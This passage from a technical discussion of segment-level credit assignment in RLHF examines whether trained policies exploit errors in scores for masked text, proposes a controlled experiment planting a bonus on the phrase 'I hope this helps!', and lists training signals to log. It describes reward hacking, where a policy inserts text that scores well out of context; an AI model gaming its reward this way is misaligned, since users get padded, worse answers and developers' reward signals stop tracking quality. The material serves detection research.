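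When the smaller model graded each team member separately, its score for the team exceeded the true pass rate by 0.25 on held-out problems. Giving every member the full reward led to the same gap. Under a third rule, each member's credit was the change in score when a newly generated contribution replaced its own, and the gap was only 0.03. This rule, which resembles filling in masked text with likely text, reduced gaming of the reward.

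The project didn't involve masked text. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.25 with separate grades and from 0.10 to 0.03 with replaced contributions. The difference between these two rules rose only from 0.21 to 0.22, although Park describes the effect as growing with training.

None of these experiments isolates whether the policy increasingly exploits the credits as it adapts. Doing so would require measuring credit errors repeatedly on the policy's own responses, or deliberately changing the errors while keeping everything else the same.

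### A test with two reward models

One way to isolate exploitation is to train two policies on reward models that agree on every complete response but differ on masked ones. The second reward model doesn't have to be a new network. The attribution code already knows which texts it has altered, so it can add an error to those scores:

- r₂(text) = r₁(text) + b if the text is masked and contains a target phrase
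- r₂(text) = r₁(text) in all other cases

Slack and colleagues had to train a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones. No detector is needed here, so the two models agree exactly on complete responses, no matter how much the policy changes.

Suppose the target phrase is "I hope this helps!" and b is 3. With exact Shapley values and v(empty) fixed at 0, the added error raises the phrase's credit by b(N − 1)/N and lowers every other segment's credit by b/N, where N is the number of segments. In the three-sentence bridge response, the credit for the date falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the credit for the sentence about traffic falls from 1.0 to 0, and the credit for the pleasantry rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while the total stays at 5.

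Both policies should start from the same model and train on the same prompts with SCAR at α = 1. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. A third policy, trained on sparse reward, would be a baseline for both reward models, because they score complete responses identically. An independent scorer would then judge all the policies' answers, ideally people or a model from another family trained on different preference data.

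A fourth policy would help to measure the effect of noise. It would receive the same bonus b, but for a randomly chosen segment of each response. The three explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Use of the target phrase | Quality according to the independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy credit | No change | Similar losses with the random and targeted bonuses |
| Biased credit without exploitation | No change | Larger loss with the targeted bonus |
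| Exploitation | Rises during training | May fall as the phrase displaces useful content |

Moving the bonus to a different phrase halfway through training would be a further check. If the second phrase then becomes more common, the policy is following the credit. Testing several values of b would show how large an error has to be before it affects training. The experiment should also vary the phrase's starting frequency, because Shang and colleagues' theory predicts that errors on very rare text will barely affect training. Repeating the experiment with RED would test whether errors on unfinished text cancel when each token's advantage includes all later rewards.

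Added errors can show that a policy is able to exploit masked scores, but not how often ordinary reward models make errors it could exploit. A second experiment could use naturally occurring differences, for example by using the same reward model for two policies but replacing masked text with blanks for one and padding tokens for the other. A given complete response would get the same score in both cases, so any consistent difference between the policies would have to come from the masked scores. Wu and colleagues' comparison of replacement tokens was similar, but it used gradient estimates and measured only final accuracy.

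### What to log during training

Developers can look for signs of exploitation without a controlled experiment. Saving a fixed set of responses at the start of training helps. If the reward model, the replacement and the attribution method stay the same, these responses keep the same credits, apart from sampling error. A growing error on the policy's new responses must then come from changes in what the policy writes.

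Developers can track the average scores of fragments (single segments and partial responses) as well as complete responses. If fragments gain 3 points while complete responses gain 0.5, the policy may be writing segments that score well out of context. This could be harmless, because clear sentences often make sense on their own, so someone should read the highest-scoring fragments. If the method measures v(empty), the score of the fully blanked response, instead of fixing it at 0, developers should also record it, because a fall in v(empty) raises the total reward.

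**Credit for later segments.** To detect credit shifting from earlier text to endings, developers can record how many points of credit the final third of each response receives. Percentages are unreliable when credits are negative or sum to nearly zero. More credit at the end isn't suspicious by itself, because good answers often build toward a conclusion, but it is more worrying if the complete response's score stays flat or falls. VinePPO's method of averaging over new continuations can provide a second estimate for a sample of responses. If SCAR's credit for the endings rises but the second estimate doesn't, the rise probably comes from the scores for masked text.

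Credit for each part of a response can be computed by blanking the part out, deleting it or replacing it with newly written text. If these three methods rank the parts very differently at the start of training, that suggests noise or bias. If the rankings continue to agree on the saved responses but agree less on the policy's new ones, the policy may be moving toward text whose credit depends on the replacement method. Good agreement doesn't prove that the credits are correct, because all three methods could share an error, such as giving too much credit to certain positions.

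Simple versions of these checks take little compute. For a response with ten segments, scoring each segment alone and then each version with one segment missing takes 20 calls to the reward model. Doing this for 100 responses with three replacements takes 6,000 calls, about as many as SCAR needs to calculate credits for 60 such responses. Newly written replacements also require compute to generate the text.

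Nadaf proposes similar monitoring while the reward model itself is in training. Software would run the same test cases every set number of steps and raise an alarm if, for instance, the model began to reward a flaw it used to penalize. Nadaf has not yet tested this.

If one of these signs appears, lowering α can help developers find the cause. Suppose the credit for endings has been rising while the complete score has stayed flat. Developers could restart from an earlier checkpoint and train two copies, one with the original α and one with a lower α. If the trend continues only in the first copy, the credits are probably driving it. If it continues in both, the cause is more likely the complete score or the training data.
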